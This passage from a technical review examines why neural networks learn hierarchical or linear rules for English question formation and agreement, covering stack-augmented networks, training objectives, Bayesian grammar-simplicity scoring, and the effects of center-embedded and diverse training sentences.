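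Over four seeds, average accuracy on the generalization set rose from 42.1% to 99.6% for questions and from 47.2% to 90.4% for tense. The best of the four unmodified networks reached only 67% on questions, even after 500,000 steps. The modified networks also settled much sooner on questions, after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000, but only slightly sooner on tense. Making the internal computation follow the correct phrases therefore changes which rule the network learns.

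### Adding a stack

Both successful uses of trees relied on parses from outside the network. DuSell and Cotterell instead gave networks a stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases, which the networks had to learn to use. A stack is a list that a program can read and change only at the top. Parsing programs use stacks because the phrase that opened last has to close first. When a parser reaches "who" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", it can put the unfinished main clause on the stack, process the relative clause, and then take the main clause off again.

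An ordinary stack does not work with gradient-based training, since adding an item (a push) or removing one (a pop) is all or nothing. A superposition stack gets around this by doing each partially. At every word the network assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone, and the new stack is a mixture:

new stack = p(push) · (old stack with a new vector on top) + p(stay) · (old stack) + p(pop) · (old stack without its top vector).

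The network then reads the top vector. With one blended stack, however, it has trouble keeping rival analyses of an unfinished sentence apart. A nondeterministic stack tracks every possible sequence of operations. It simulates a machine that has a small number of internal states and labels the items on its stack, and the weight of each operation can depend on the current state and the label on top. The basic reading is a weighted average,

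r = Σ ψ(π)v(π) / Σ ψ(π),

where π runs over all sequences of operations so far, ψ(π) is the product of the weights in a sequence, and v(π) is the vector that the sequence leaves on top. DuSell and Cotterell used three states and three labels, and the network receives a separate share of this average for each of the nine combinations. The superposition stack is the special case with one state and one label, where an operation's weight cannot vary with the analysis it continues.

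They added each kind of stack to a transformer, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, all with about 200,000 parameters. In the five-layer transformer, the stack replaced the third layer's attention mechanism. Every network was trained on next-word prediction with early stopping. Each score below is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, averaged over five runs, so comparisons with earlier scores are approximate. The tense task here is simplified so that every verb uses "do", as in "some newts did smile".

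| Network | In-distribution questions, whole sentence | Withheld questions, first word | Withheld questions, whole sentence | Tense, main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.9% | 65% | 0.5% | 15% |
| with superposition stack | 99.9% | 33% | 4% | 37% |
| with nondeterministic stack | 99.9% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Simple recurrent network | 47% | 66% | 0% | 4% |
| with superposition stack | 2% | 42% | 0% | 4% |
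| with nondeterministic stack | 3% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| LSTM | 0.3% | 50% | 0% | 4% |
| with superposition stack | 0.2% | 50% | 0% | 4% |
| with nondeterministic stack | 0.2% | 50% | 0% | 1% |

Only the transformers learned the in-distribution task, so the recurrent networks' scores near 50% on the first word probably reflect guessing. DuSell and Cotterell attribute the recurrent networks' failure to the fixed size of the hidden state, which has to hold the entire statement until the network copies it out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because McCoy and colleagues' GRU and LSTM without attention, which had larger hidden states, got 88% and 94% of in-distribution outputs right.

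The evidence that a nondeterministic stack helps the transformer is strongest on whole sentences. Without the stack, the transformer usually began the question with the main auxiliary, but it gave the complete hierarchical question a probability of only 0.5%, against 11% for the complete linear one. With the stack, the probabilities were 32% and 2%. The eight-point gain on the first word is much less certain, because the standard deviation across runs was 25 points without the stack and 15 with it. Adding a second nondeterministic stack layer raised the first-word score to 86% but lowered the whole-sentence score to 19%.

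On the tense task, even the best stack network slightly favored the linear rule. On the original version of that task, which uses verbs such as "smiled", none of the transformers scored much above 10%, and adding a nondeterministic stack did not help (6% with one, 9% without). A stack makes nested structure easier to represent, but the network may use it for something else or hardly use it at all.

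### What the comparisons isolate

A tree-structured network can learn linear rules as well as hierarchical ones. McCoy and colleagues showed this by adding disambiguating examples to the training data, which favored the hierarchical rule in some datasets and the linear rule in others. The tree-structured GRU and the ordinary GRU both learned to front either the main auxiliary or the first one, depending on the dataset, with 100% accuracy. On tense, each network again did equally well with either rule. The tree structure made the hierarchical rule more likely when the training data fit both rules, but data that clearly supported the linear rule overrode this bias.

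The comparisons also don't give a ranking of architectures that holds across tasks. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on four strings of the form "aaaabaaaa", where the correct output is both the middle symbol and the fifth, so a network might learn either rule. On strings of other lengths, 69 of 100 transformers and 30 of 100 LSTMs with attention always gave the middle symbol, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni count as the hierarchical answer. All 100 convolutional networks, which process short windows of neighboring symbols, gave the fifth.

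The middle of a string is a minimal kind of hierarchy, and a network could find it by counting. But the disagreement with McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs may come from dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a rate of 50%, while McCoy and colleagues used 10%. At low rates, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's networks also moved toward the linear answer. An apparent property of the LSTM may therefore be partly an effect of the dropout rate.

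Initial weights can also confound comparisons between architectures, because most comparisons draw them at random in a standard way. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning, which trains on many small tasks to find initial weights and learning rates suited to new ones. When four architectures learned simple concepts from five example images, their accuracy ranged from 64% to 72% with random initial weights and from 82% to 86% after meta-learning. None of the tasks involved syntax, and every architecture did poorly on tasks far from those in its meta-training. Even so, much of what looks like an architectural bias could depend on the initial weights.

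The training objective may also affect which rule a network learns. In their 2022 work on tree-like computation, Murty and colleagues trained encoders on the same sentences with two different objectives. The best-fitting trees moved closer to correct syntax during training when the task was to translate the sentences into logical formulas, but not when it was to fill in missing words. The recurrent networks in McCoy and colleagues' table were all trained to turn one sentence into another, so their scores may not predict how the same designs would do with next-word prediction. For transformers, Ahuja and colleagues' experiments already suggested that the objective was one reason for Petty and Frank's negative result. DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer adds to that evidence. Its training stopped early, as in Petty and Frank's work, but it was trained on next-word prediction and got the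 first word right 65% of the time. It also differed from Petty and Frank's networks in depth and size, so the comparison does not isolate the objective.

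## The training objective and the simplest account of the data

Petty and Frank trained their transformers to turn one sentence into another, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word of both sentences. Ahuja and colleagues thought this difference probably explained the conflicting results. They trained transformers on ambiguous data with five objectives, and only next-word prediction gave high generalization accuracy on every task. They argue that a network trained to predict every word needs a description of whole sentences, and that the simplest description of a varied set of sentences is hierarchical. The evidence that the objective affects generalization is fairly strong, but their explanation rests on two datasets and one way of measuring simplicity.

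### What each objective scores

The objectives differ in which parts of an example count toward the loss. One example pairs the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" with its question, for 21 tokens in total. The first ten tokens are the statement and its period, the eleventh marks the request for a question, and the last ten are the question.

| Objective | What the network does | What the loss scores |
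|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | predicts each token from the ones before it | all 21 tokens |
| Sequence-to-sequence | reads the statement with an encoder and writes the question with a decoder | the ten tokens of the question |
| Prefix language modeling | reads the statement and writes the question with a single stack of layers | the ten tokens of the question |
| Classification | reads the statement and picks one of four auxiliaries | one label, "does" |
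| Cloze completion | reads both sentences and fills gaps in the question | three gaps |

In cloze completion, the gaps are the places in the question that have an auxiliary or where the statement had one. In this example, the right answers are "does" at the front, "empty" after "walrus", and "do" after "that".

The most informative comparison is between next-word prediction and prefix language modeling. In Ahuja and colleagues' main version, both use the same kind of network, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The only difference is that prefix language modeling doesn't penalize errors in predicting the statement. Sequence-to-sequence training doesn't penalize them either, but it also adds a separate encoder in which every position can attend to the whole statement.

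Classification is also at a disadvantage because its output is a single auxiliary, so its training set cannot include the copying pairs, the only examples in the question data with a relative clause on a subject. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copying pairs from next-word training, generalization accuracy on English questions fell sharply, but accuracy on tense hardly changed. The poor results of classification on questions may therefore be partly due to the missing copying pairs.

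### Results on five tasks

The comparison covered three tasks besides English questions and tense. In German questions, the word that moves to the front is a form of "können" (can) or "haben" (have). In the passive task, the network turns "The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans" into "Your orangutans were confused by the zebra upon the yak". The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and the linear rule moves the second noun, which in this sentence is "yak". In the training examples, the second noun is always the object. The last task, simple agreement, involves no transformation. The network trains on present-tense sentences such as "My zebra by the yak swims", and is tested on whether it assigns a higher probability to "swims" than to "swim" after "My zebra by the yaks".

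Ahuja and colleagues trained five seeds for each combination of objective and task, mostly for 300,000 steps. Nearly all the networks, whatever their objective, came close to 100% on in-distribution sentences. With next-word prediction, average generalization accuracy was about 75% on English questions and on tense, and close to 100% on the other three tasks. At least one next-word seed reached 100% on every task. No seed did with the other objectives, except that sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense and prefix modeling on the passive.

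The German result is surprising given the English one, because the task is the same. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the German sentences contain more clues to their structure. "Können" takes an infinitive and "haben" takes a participle, so a verb's form depends on its auxiliary, whereas every auxiliary in the English data takes the same verb form.

The good sequence-to-sequence score on tense is probably misleading. The subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so a network can get every main verb right by matching it to the first noun, without using phrases. Ahuja and colleagues looked for signs of this shortcut with Murty and colleagues' measure of how tree-like a network's computation is. This measure rose during next-word training but stayed low throughout sequence-to-sequence training. They also trained simple classifiers to read each word's category, such as "singular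 noun", from the network's final vectors. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for the next-word network and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network. Neither test shows directly that the sequence-to-sequence network used the first noun, but both suggest that it had little information about sentence structure.

A network trained on next-word prediction can use the same shortcut. For simple agreement, Ahuja and colleagues ruled it out by scoring every verb in the sentence, including those inside relative clauses. Matching every verb to the first noun gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the next-word transformers did much better.

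### How robust the effect is

Ahuja and colleagues tried different settings for the other objectives, but none brought another objective up to the next-word average on English questions. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32, and the size of the vectors from 64 to 1,024, changing one setting at a time. The closest was a prefix model with 12 layers, which averaged 60%. Three of its five seeds reached 100%, so the other two must have ended near 0%.

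That near miss weakens the case somewhat. If runs end at either 0% or 100% and 60% of them succeed, an average over five seeds has a standard error of 22 points, so five seeds are too few to distinguish 60% from 75%. On German questions and the passive, some prefix models did as well as models trained on next-word prediction. So at least at some depths, a network can learn the hierarchical rule without being penalized for mispredicting the statement.

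The prefix models also show that something besides the choice of scored tokens matters. When Ahuja and colleagues let the positions in the statement attend to later words as well as earlier ones, the prefix models failed on questions in both languages and on the passive, although the loss covered the same tokens as before. Sequence-to-sequence networks, which also read the statement in both directions, failed on these tasks too. Reading strictly from left to right seems to help, but the experiments don't explain why.

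The effect also appears in a recurrent network. Ahuja and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU on English questions, and it learned the hierarchical rule with next-word prediction but not with sequence-to-sequence training. McCoy and colleagues had also tested GRUs, and one without attention scored 1% on these questions. The training objective may therefore explain part of recurrent networks' apparent bias toward the linear rule, though this replication covers only one type of network and one task.

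Next-word prediction does not guarantee the hierarchical rule either, since Murty and colleagues' shallowest and deepest networks rarely learned it.

### Why predicting every word might matter

If a network only had to choose the first word of a question, the linear rule would look simpler. It needs a list of auxiliaries and a way to find the first one, while the hierarchical rule also needs a way to identify clauses and phrases, which the text does not mark. This is why Chomsky thought a learner with no special preparation would try the linear rule first.

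In next-word training, however, the first word of the question is one of 21 predictions. Many of the others also depend on structure. After "My unicorn who the dogs do confuse", for example, the next auxiliary must be singular to agree with "unicorn", even though "dogs" is closer. A description based on word order needs separate instructions for each arrangement of nouns and clauses, while one based on phrases can define a noun phrase once and reuse the definition for subjects and objects. Once a network has a phrase-based description, it may need little extra machinery to find the main clause's auxiliary.

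Machine learning researchers use the term simplicity bias for a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They usually invoke it to explain why large networks generalize instead of memorizing their training data. In the question task both rules generalize, so simplicity bias is useful only with a measure of which one is simpler. Ahuja and colleagues took their measure from research on how children learn language.

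### Scoring a grammar

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether an ideal learner could discover phrase structure from ordinary speech to a child. Their learner can represent both hierarchical and linear grammars and has no initial preference between the two types. It chooses by Bayes' rule:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G),

where G is a grammar and D is the set of sentences. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the grammar given the data. On the right are the likelihood, which is high if the grammar predicts the observed sentences well, and the prior, which is high if the grammar is simple.

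A grammar here is a list of rewriting rules with probabilities. A context-free grammar can rewrite one symbol as two others, for example a sentence as a noun phrase and a verb phrase, which lets it build nested phrases. A regular grammar can only produce a word and move on to one more symbol, so it builds a sentence from left to right. At one extreme, a flat grammar is a memorized list of sentences, which fits the data perfectly but is very long. At the other, a one-state grammar lets any word follow any other, so it is very short but fits poorly. The "words" in all these grammars are categories such as "singular noun", and a sequence of them is called a sentence type.

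The prior treats writing a grammar as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities. In Ahuja and colleagues' version,

p(G) = p(n) · Π p(Pₖ) · p(θₖ) · Π p(Rₖ,ᵢ),

where the first product runs over the grammar's n symbols and the second over the rules for each symbol. Pₖ is the number of rules for symbol k, θₖ is the set of probabilities attached to them, and Rₖ,ᵢ is what the i-th rule puts in the symbol's place. Word categories do not count toward n.

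The number of symbols follows a geometric distribution, p(n) = 0.5ⁿ, so each additional symbol halves the prior, as does each additional rule for a symbol. The contents of a rule lower the prior further. In a context-free grammar with 25 symbols, a rule that produces two symbols has a probability of 1/2 for its form and 1/25 for each symbol, or 1/1,250 in total. Including the factor of 1/2 for adding a rule, this lowers the natural logarithm of the prior by about 7.8, not counting the further reduction for specifying the rule's probability. A grammar that needs many rules therefore has a much lower prior and has to predict the data better to compensate.

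A grammar's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the sentence types in the data. Since the probabilities of all the sentence types it allows add up to one, any that never occur leave less probability for those that do. The likelihood therefore penalizes grammars that are too permissive.

### What the ideal learner chooses

Perfors and colleagues applied this measure to 21,671 sentences, of 2,336 types, that adults had spoken to a child called Adam. To see how the amount of data matters, they also scored smaller sets of only the more frequent types. The memorized list had the highest posterior with 8 types, the one-state grammar with 37 or 67, and a context-free grammar with 268 or more.

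A regular grammar needs a separate group of rules for each position where a noun phrase with a relative clause can appear, such as subject and object, while a context-free grammar describes the phrase once. On the full set, the best handwritten context-free grammar had 120 rules and the best regular one had 169. The context-free grammar fit the data worse because it allowed more sentences that never occurred, which lowered its log likelihood by 415 relative to the regular grammar. But its simplicity added 516 to its log probability, and the difference of 101 makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular grammar. Even with only one hour of recorded conversation as data, a context-free grammar was the most probable.

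The winning grammar also handles the questions at the center of Chomsky's argument. It accepts "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and rejects "Are eagles that alive can fly?", although Adam's data contain no questions of this type. The data do contain simple questions and noun phrases with relative clauses, and a grammar built from phrases can combine the two. The regular grammars rejected the correct question. A learner could thus get such questions right because the correct form follows from the simplest grammar of the other sentences it has heard.

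Perfors and colleagues present this as showing what is possible in principle. They assume that the learner already knows the category of each word and can search effectively through all possible grammars. Their grammars distinguish acceptable questions from unacceptable ones but do not derive questions from statements, so the problem is slightly different from choosing which auxiliary to move.

### The same measure applied to transformers

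Ahuja and colleagues used the measure to predict what a transformer would learn. They chose simple agreement because a task with pairs of sentences would require a more complicated kind of grammar. They wrote a context-free grammar in which each verb agrees with its subject and a regular grammar in which it agrees with the most recent noun. Each grammar produces 180 sentence types, and 120 of them are common to both. They trained the transformer on these 120 ambiguous types. They tested for the hierarchical rule with the 60 types that only the context-free grammar produces, and for the linear rule with the 60 that only the regular grammar produces.

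They also wrote a smaller pair of grammars without relative clauses. Each grammar produces 18 types, and the two have 12 in common. For each pair of grammars, they generated 50,000 training sentences for the transformers by filling in the shared types with words.

| Training data | Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Log posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types | Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
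| 120 types | Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| 120 types | One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
| 120 types | Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| 12 types | One-state | −51 | −121 | −172 |
| 12 types | Context-free | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 types | Regular | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| 12 types | Flat | −281 | −30 | −311 |

Each posterior is the sum of the two columns before it, apart from rounding, and leaves out a constant that is the same for every grammar. Values closer to zero are better. The flat grammar gives each of the 120 sentence types a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. No grammar can fit the data better, but listing all 120 types lowers its prior so much that the flat grammar has the worst posterior.

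With 120 types, the context-free grammar is clearly the most probable. The regular grammar fits slightly better, by 23, but it needs 41 symbols and 63 rules, compared with 25 and 38. This gives the context-free grammar an advantage of 252 in the prior and an overall lead of 229, making it about 10⁹⁹ times as probable as the regular one. With only 12 types, there is much less repetition for rules to summarize. The context-free grammar still leads the regular one, by 17, but the one-state grammar is more probable than both because its poor fit lowers its score only a little on so small a set.

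The transformers trained on 120 types scored close to 100% on the main verb of the hierarchical test sentences, and assigned those sentences much higher probability than the ones that follow the linear rule. The transformers trained on 12 types scored about 50% and assigned both kinds of test sentence about the same probability. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the networks generalize in line with the simplest grammar for their training data, which is hierarchical for the 120 types but follows neither rule for the 12 types.

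### How far the evidence supports the explanation

The match is encouraging, but it is based on two datasets that differ in more than their posteriors. The larger one has relative clauses and ten times as many sentence types, so any theory in which variety favors the hierarchical rule would predict the same result. Neither dataset favors the linear rule. A stricter test would use ambiguous data for which the regular grammar has the highest posterior, and check whether the transformer follows the linear rule.

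The result for 12 types is also hard to interpret. If the context-free and regular grammars were the only candidates, the measure would predict the hierarchical rule here too. It predicts no preference only because the one-state grammar is included, but a learner that used that grammar would ignore agreement and score about 50% on familiar sentences as well.

The researchers wrote the grammars by hand, and someone else might have written a more economical regular grammar. To address this, Ahuja and colleagues used an automatic search that tries merging every pair of symbols at each step and keeps the merger that most improves the posterior, until none does. With 120 types, the context-free grammar improved from −1006 to −984 and the regular one from −1235 to −1051. The context-free grammar remained ahead, but its lead shrank from 229 to 67, so more than two thirds of the original gap came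 from the way the regular grammar had been written. This kind of search can also stop before it finds the best grammar.

With 12 types, the search changed which grammar scored best. The merged context-free grammar reached −155, ahead of the merged regular grammar at −159 and the one-state grammar at −172. But it no longer had the hierarchical rule and now produced sentences of both kinds. It arguably matches the transformers better than the one-state grammar does, since they assigned the two kinds about equal probability.

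The result could also depend on the choice of prior, so Ahuja and colleagues varied the two parameters that set how strongly the prior penalizes additional symbols and rules. They tried 49 combinations, with each parameter ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. The context-free grammar beat the regular one on 120 types every time, before and after merging, and the one-state grammar always won among the handwritten grammars on 12 types. This shows that the result does not depend on the value of 0.5. But for the handwritten grammars, the outcome on 120 types was close to certain in advance. The context-free grammar has fewer symbols and rules, so any prior that only changes the strength of these penalties will favor it.

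A more serious problem is that the likelihoods in the table count each of the 120 sentence types once, while the transformer trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 per type. If every sentence counted, the regular grammar's advantage in likelihood over the context-free grammar would grow from 23 to about 9,600, more than the 252 it loses in the prior. The regular grammar would overtake the context-free grammar once each type counted about 11 times. With the full 417, the memorized list would beat both grammars.

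Perfors and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they scored all 21,671 sentences instead of the 2,336 types, a regular grammar won by about 10,000. They argued that speakers store common sentences such as "How's it going?" and reuse them whole, so repetitions are weak evidence about the grammar. They then scored a model that combines a grammar with a memory for earlier sentences, and a context-free grammar won again, by about 300. This argument is reasonable for people, but a transformer's training loss includes a term for every word of every sentence it sees, repeated or not. The explanation therefore needs a separate reason for the network to behave as if only types counted, and the experiments do not provide one.

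Finally, the simplest grammar may be one of several influences on the rule a network learns. A grammar's posterior depends only on the grammar and the data, but the learned rule also depends on the network. When Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the 12 types, those with two layers followed the linear rule and those with more than four showed no preference. The seeds that gave different results on English questions also had the same training data. DuSell and Cotterell made the hierarchical question more probable by adding a stack, without changing the data or the objective. They think the data matter too, since the benefit of a stack varied by task.

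Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. They describe what an ideal learner would do and do not claim that transformers contain these grammars or compare them. In separate pruning experiments, they looked for the two rules inside trained networks by removing attention heads. The Bayesian account also does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears so late in training.

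### Simple in which language?

The posterior has an equivalent form that makes the role of notation clearer. An efficient code can represent an event of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the sum

−log₂ p(G) − log₂ p(D | G)

is the number of bits needed to write down the grammar and then use it to write down the data. Choosing the grammar with the smallest total is known as the minimum description length principle. For the 120 sentence types, the handwritten context-free grammar needs about 1,451 bits in all and the regular one about 1,782.

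These lengths depend on the notation used to write the grammar. The regular grammars in this comparison cannot refer directly to "the most recent noun", so they keep track of whether that noun was singular or plural by using different symbols for the two cases. They need such duplicates at many points in the sentence. In a notation with an instruction to match the most recent noun, a single rule could replace many of these duplicates. A grammar for the linear rule would then be much shorter and might win the comparison.

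Perfors and colleagues recount that in 1980 Chomsky explained children's preference for hierarchical rules by proposing that the mind's notation for grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost." A learner with that notation could not consider the linear rule. Chomsky added that this limit is a property of one specific theory and does not follow from any general theory of representation. A learner whose notation treats word order as basic would favor the linear rule instead.

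A general result limits this dependence. If two programming languages can both express any computation, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. With enough data, that amount becomes negligible relative to the total program length. But it may still be larger than the difference in length between two rules, so the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler.

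Perfors and colleagues accept that a very different notation would probably change their results. This hardly weakens their argument, because they only need to show that some reasonable learner could discover phrase structure without a built-in preference for it. Ahuja and colleagues, however, want to explain what transformers do, so their measure of simplicity has to match transformers' inductive bias, and a count of symbols and rewriting rules may not. What is easy for a transformer depends on its attention, its depth and the way training adjusts its weights. A few attention heads might be enough to find the most recent noun, even though a regular grammar needs many symbols to do so.

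One alternative is to measure simplicity in the network itself. In their work on grokking, Varma and colleagues compared circuits by the size of the weights needed to give confident answers. In the syntax experiments, though, the overall size of the weights did not distinguish the networks that learned the hierarchical rule from those that did not. A better measure would have to score the simplicity of each rule for a particular network before training, since a score inferred from the rule the network learned could not explain why it learned that rule.

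## Which sentences are in the training set

The rule a network learns for questions also depends on training sentences that are not questions. Qin and colleagues kept the question pairs in McCoy and colleagues' dataset, changed the pairs in which the network only copies a sentence, and trained transformers from 50 seeds on each version. The networks learned the hierarchical rule, the linear rule or neither, depending on the copying pairs.

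### Center embedding in the copying pairs

In a right-branching sentence such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes after the main verb. In a center-embedded sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", it comes between the subject and its verb, so the two rules move different auxiliaries to the front. McCoy and colleagues therefore had to leave center-embedded statements out of the question pairs but could include them in the copying pairs.

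All of Qin and colleagues' networks answered in-distribution questions with 100% accuracy, but they differed on the withheld questions:

| Copying pairs in the training set | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|
| None | 75% at most |
| Right-branching only | 75% at most, with a median of about 25% |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | 0% in every run |
| 1% right-branching, 99% center-embedded | much lower than with center-embedded pairs only |
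| Center-embedded only | strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues regard 25% as random guessing, which would mean choosing among all four auxiliaries. Choosing randomly between the two auxiliaries in the sentence would give about 50%, so these networks may instead have applied the linear rule to only some types of sentence.

The withheld questions all come from center-embedded statements, but familiarity with such statements alone probably doesn't explain why center-embedded copying pairs help. The training set with 1% center embedding contained about 500 such statements, and every network trained on it learned the linear rule.

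The tense task provides stronger evidence against this explanation. Its transformation pairs can include center-embedded sentences, because a sentence stays ambiguous as long as its nouns match in number. An example is "The keys that unlock the cabinets are on the table". Qin and colleagues compared these with sentences that contain a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", which they also call right-branching because no clause interrupts the main one. They varied the share of center-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% without changing the size of the training set, then tested the networks on sentences of both kinds whose nouns differed in number.

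The networks preferred the hierarchical rule on center-embedded test sentences, whatever the mix of training sentences. They followed it on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" only if center-embedded sentences made up a large share of the training data. So training on one construction changed how the networks handled another that was already familiar.

Qin and colleagues explain this by what a network needs to predict a verb. In a right-branching sentence, the word or two before the verb is usually enough. An embedded clause varies in length and contains a second verb with its own subject, so tracking phrases becomes more efficient than learning word sequences. This can't be the whole explanation, because sentences with prepositional phrases favored the linear rule, even though those phrases also separate the subject from its verb. The second verb may matter more than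 the distance. In the tense task, clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", where one noun is the subject of both verbs, favored the hierarchical rule more strongly than clauses like "that the bear uses". In the question task, both types of clause favored it equally.

In the question data, the useful clue seems to be agreement between a subject and its auxiliary, as in "My unicorn who the dogs do confuse does move". Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, removed this clue by taking plural nouns, "do" and "don't" out of the grammar. The question pairs were as ambiguous as before, and the copying pairs still included center-embedded statements. Yet eight of their ten transformers followed the linear rule on every withheld question from step 50,000 on, and the other two ended at 43% and 67%. With agreement in the data,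 all ten had ended up favoring the hierarchical rule, some only slightly. So center embedding alone is usually not enough to produce the hierarchical rule, at least with this grammar, and it helps mainly when the form of the auxiliary shows which noun it belongs to.

### Indirect evidence

A training set can therefore be ambiguous about the target task and still contain evidence about sentence structure. In a copying pair, the sentence about the unicorn and the dogs fits both rules for forming questions, but it rules out a linear rule for agreement, which would require "do" after "confuse".

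*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a paper on language acquisition, defines direct evidence as examples of the phenomenon itself and indirect evidence as examples of related phenomena. For instance, a learner might use questions with "what" and "who" to work out how English moves a topic to the front of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues' dataset contains no direct evidence about which auxiliary to front, but a good deal of indirect evidence.

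In the earlier experiments, then, some of the preference that researchers had attributed to the transformer or its training objective was a response to evidence in the copying pairs. The network still needs some inductive bias, because nothing in the data requires questions and agreement to depend on the same structure. But this bias can be much less specific than a built-in preference for hierarchical rules. Qin and colleagues connect their result to the linguist David Lightfoot's view that a child can learn a rule from simple examples if the rest of the input is rich enough.

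Indirect evidence has a much weaker effect when it comes from a separate body of text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on one corpus and then on an English corpus from which they had removed sentences that reveal the hierarchical agreement rule. When the first corpus was also English, including such sentences in it raised accuracy on English agreement by 5.5 points, from 56.0% to 61.5%, where chance is 50%. The gain was 1.7 points when the first corpus was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. It was only 0.8 points when the two English corpora had separate vocabularies, so that even "the" counted as a different word in each. The researchers froze the transformer layers during the second stage, so ordinary training might give different results. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the copying and question pairs share a vocabulary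 and the network trains on both at once, which probably makes it easier to transfer structure between them.

### Competition between kinds of sentence

Mixing right-branching and center-embedded copying pairs made training less predictable. To measure this, Qin and colleagues computed each run's total variation from its generalization accuracy at regular checkpoints:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|, summed over the checkpoints t in T.

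Total variation is the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A full run has about 150 checkpoints, so a run that rises from 0% to 100% without falling has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, however late the rise comes. A run whose accuracy moves up or down by 20 points at each checkpoint has a total variation of 20 points. High values therefore identify runs whose accuracy keeps rising and falling. Qin and colleagues count a run as committed to a rule if its final generalization accuracy is above 95% or below 5%.

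Total variation was higher with balanced mixtures than when one kind of sentence dominated. Whatever the mixture, the stable runs all ended at 0% or 100%. When 10% of the copying pairs were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, although they had the same training data. Scores in between came from unstable runs, and less stable runs generally ended further from either rule. Including the unstable runs can therefore hide that the stable runs form two separate groups.

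Li and colleagues found the same two groups when they compared the output probabilities of 79 transformers trained on question formation. Among their parentheses classifiers, some one-layer networks formed a third group, which accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because they classified almost all of those correctly and the shortcut gets half of the invalid ones wrong. A network can thus treat new inputs consistently without following either rule the experimenter had in mind.

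Qin and colleagues also use competition to explain structural grokking. On the original question data, every run scored 0% on the generalization set just after the training loss leveled off, and accuracy rose only later. They argue that right-branching sentences favor the linear rule, center-embedded ones favor the hierarchical rule, and the delay lasts while these two influences compete. They report that networks trained without one of these kinds of sentence learned a rule directly, without the gradual transition.

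This could fill a gap in the efficiency account of grokking. Center-embedded statements are hard to predict without tracking phrases, so they might make the linear rule less efficient. It also offers a reason for the delay and the differences between seeds, which Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of grammars did not. But it doesn't explain why the linear rule comes first when both kinds of sentence are present from the start, or predict which seeds will end up with which rule. The evidence for competition comes from changing the data and observing the networks' accuracy, not from finding two rules inside a network.

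### How many sentence structures

The number of different structures in the training set matters as well as their kind. Qin and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, because you can turn one into the other by replacing words. In their main experiment, the number of trees among the center-embedded copying pairs varied, but the amount of data stayed the same, with 50,000 question pairs and 50,000 copying pairs in every training set.

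With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but most networks did not consistently follow either rule. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable and results differed between random seeds. With 50 or more, most runs were stable and followed the hierarchical rule. These boundaries are approximate and would probably shift with another grammar or a larger network.

Qin and colleagues describe networks as memorizing when the copying pairs have fewer than five trees. To check this, they grouped the withheld questions by structure and measured each structure's tree-edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another) from the nearest structure in the copying pairs. When the copying pairs had one tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that tree or a similar one, but accuracy fell to about 25% for distant structures. When the copying pairs had five trees,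 accuracy no longer depended on distance.

The networks had never seen a question formed from a center-embedded statement, so memorization here does not mean storing whole sentences. They had to combine what they had learned from copying with what they had learned from questions even to front the right auxiliary in a familiar structure. They could do this for the structure they knew but did not extend it to others.

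The linear rule follows the same pattern. Qin and colleagues made 99% of the copying pairs right-branching and 1% center-embedded, then varied the number of distinct trees within that 1%. Training was again least stable at intermediate diversity, and with enough trees the networks usually settled on the linear rule. This helps explain why networks settled on that rule when 1% of the copying pairs were center-embedded but not when all were right-branching. Qin and colleagues argue that right-branching statements are too uniform for a network to learn a general rule from them, because the main auxiliary always follows the subject noun. The center-embedded sentences add variety but are too few to favor the hierarchical rule. They also make the withheld construction familiar, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the added variety.

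### A theorem about diversity

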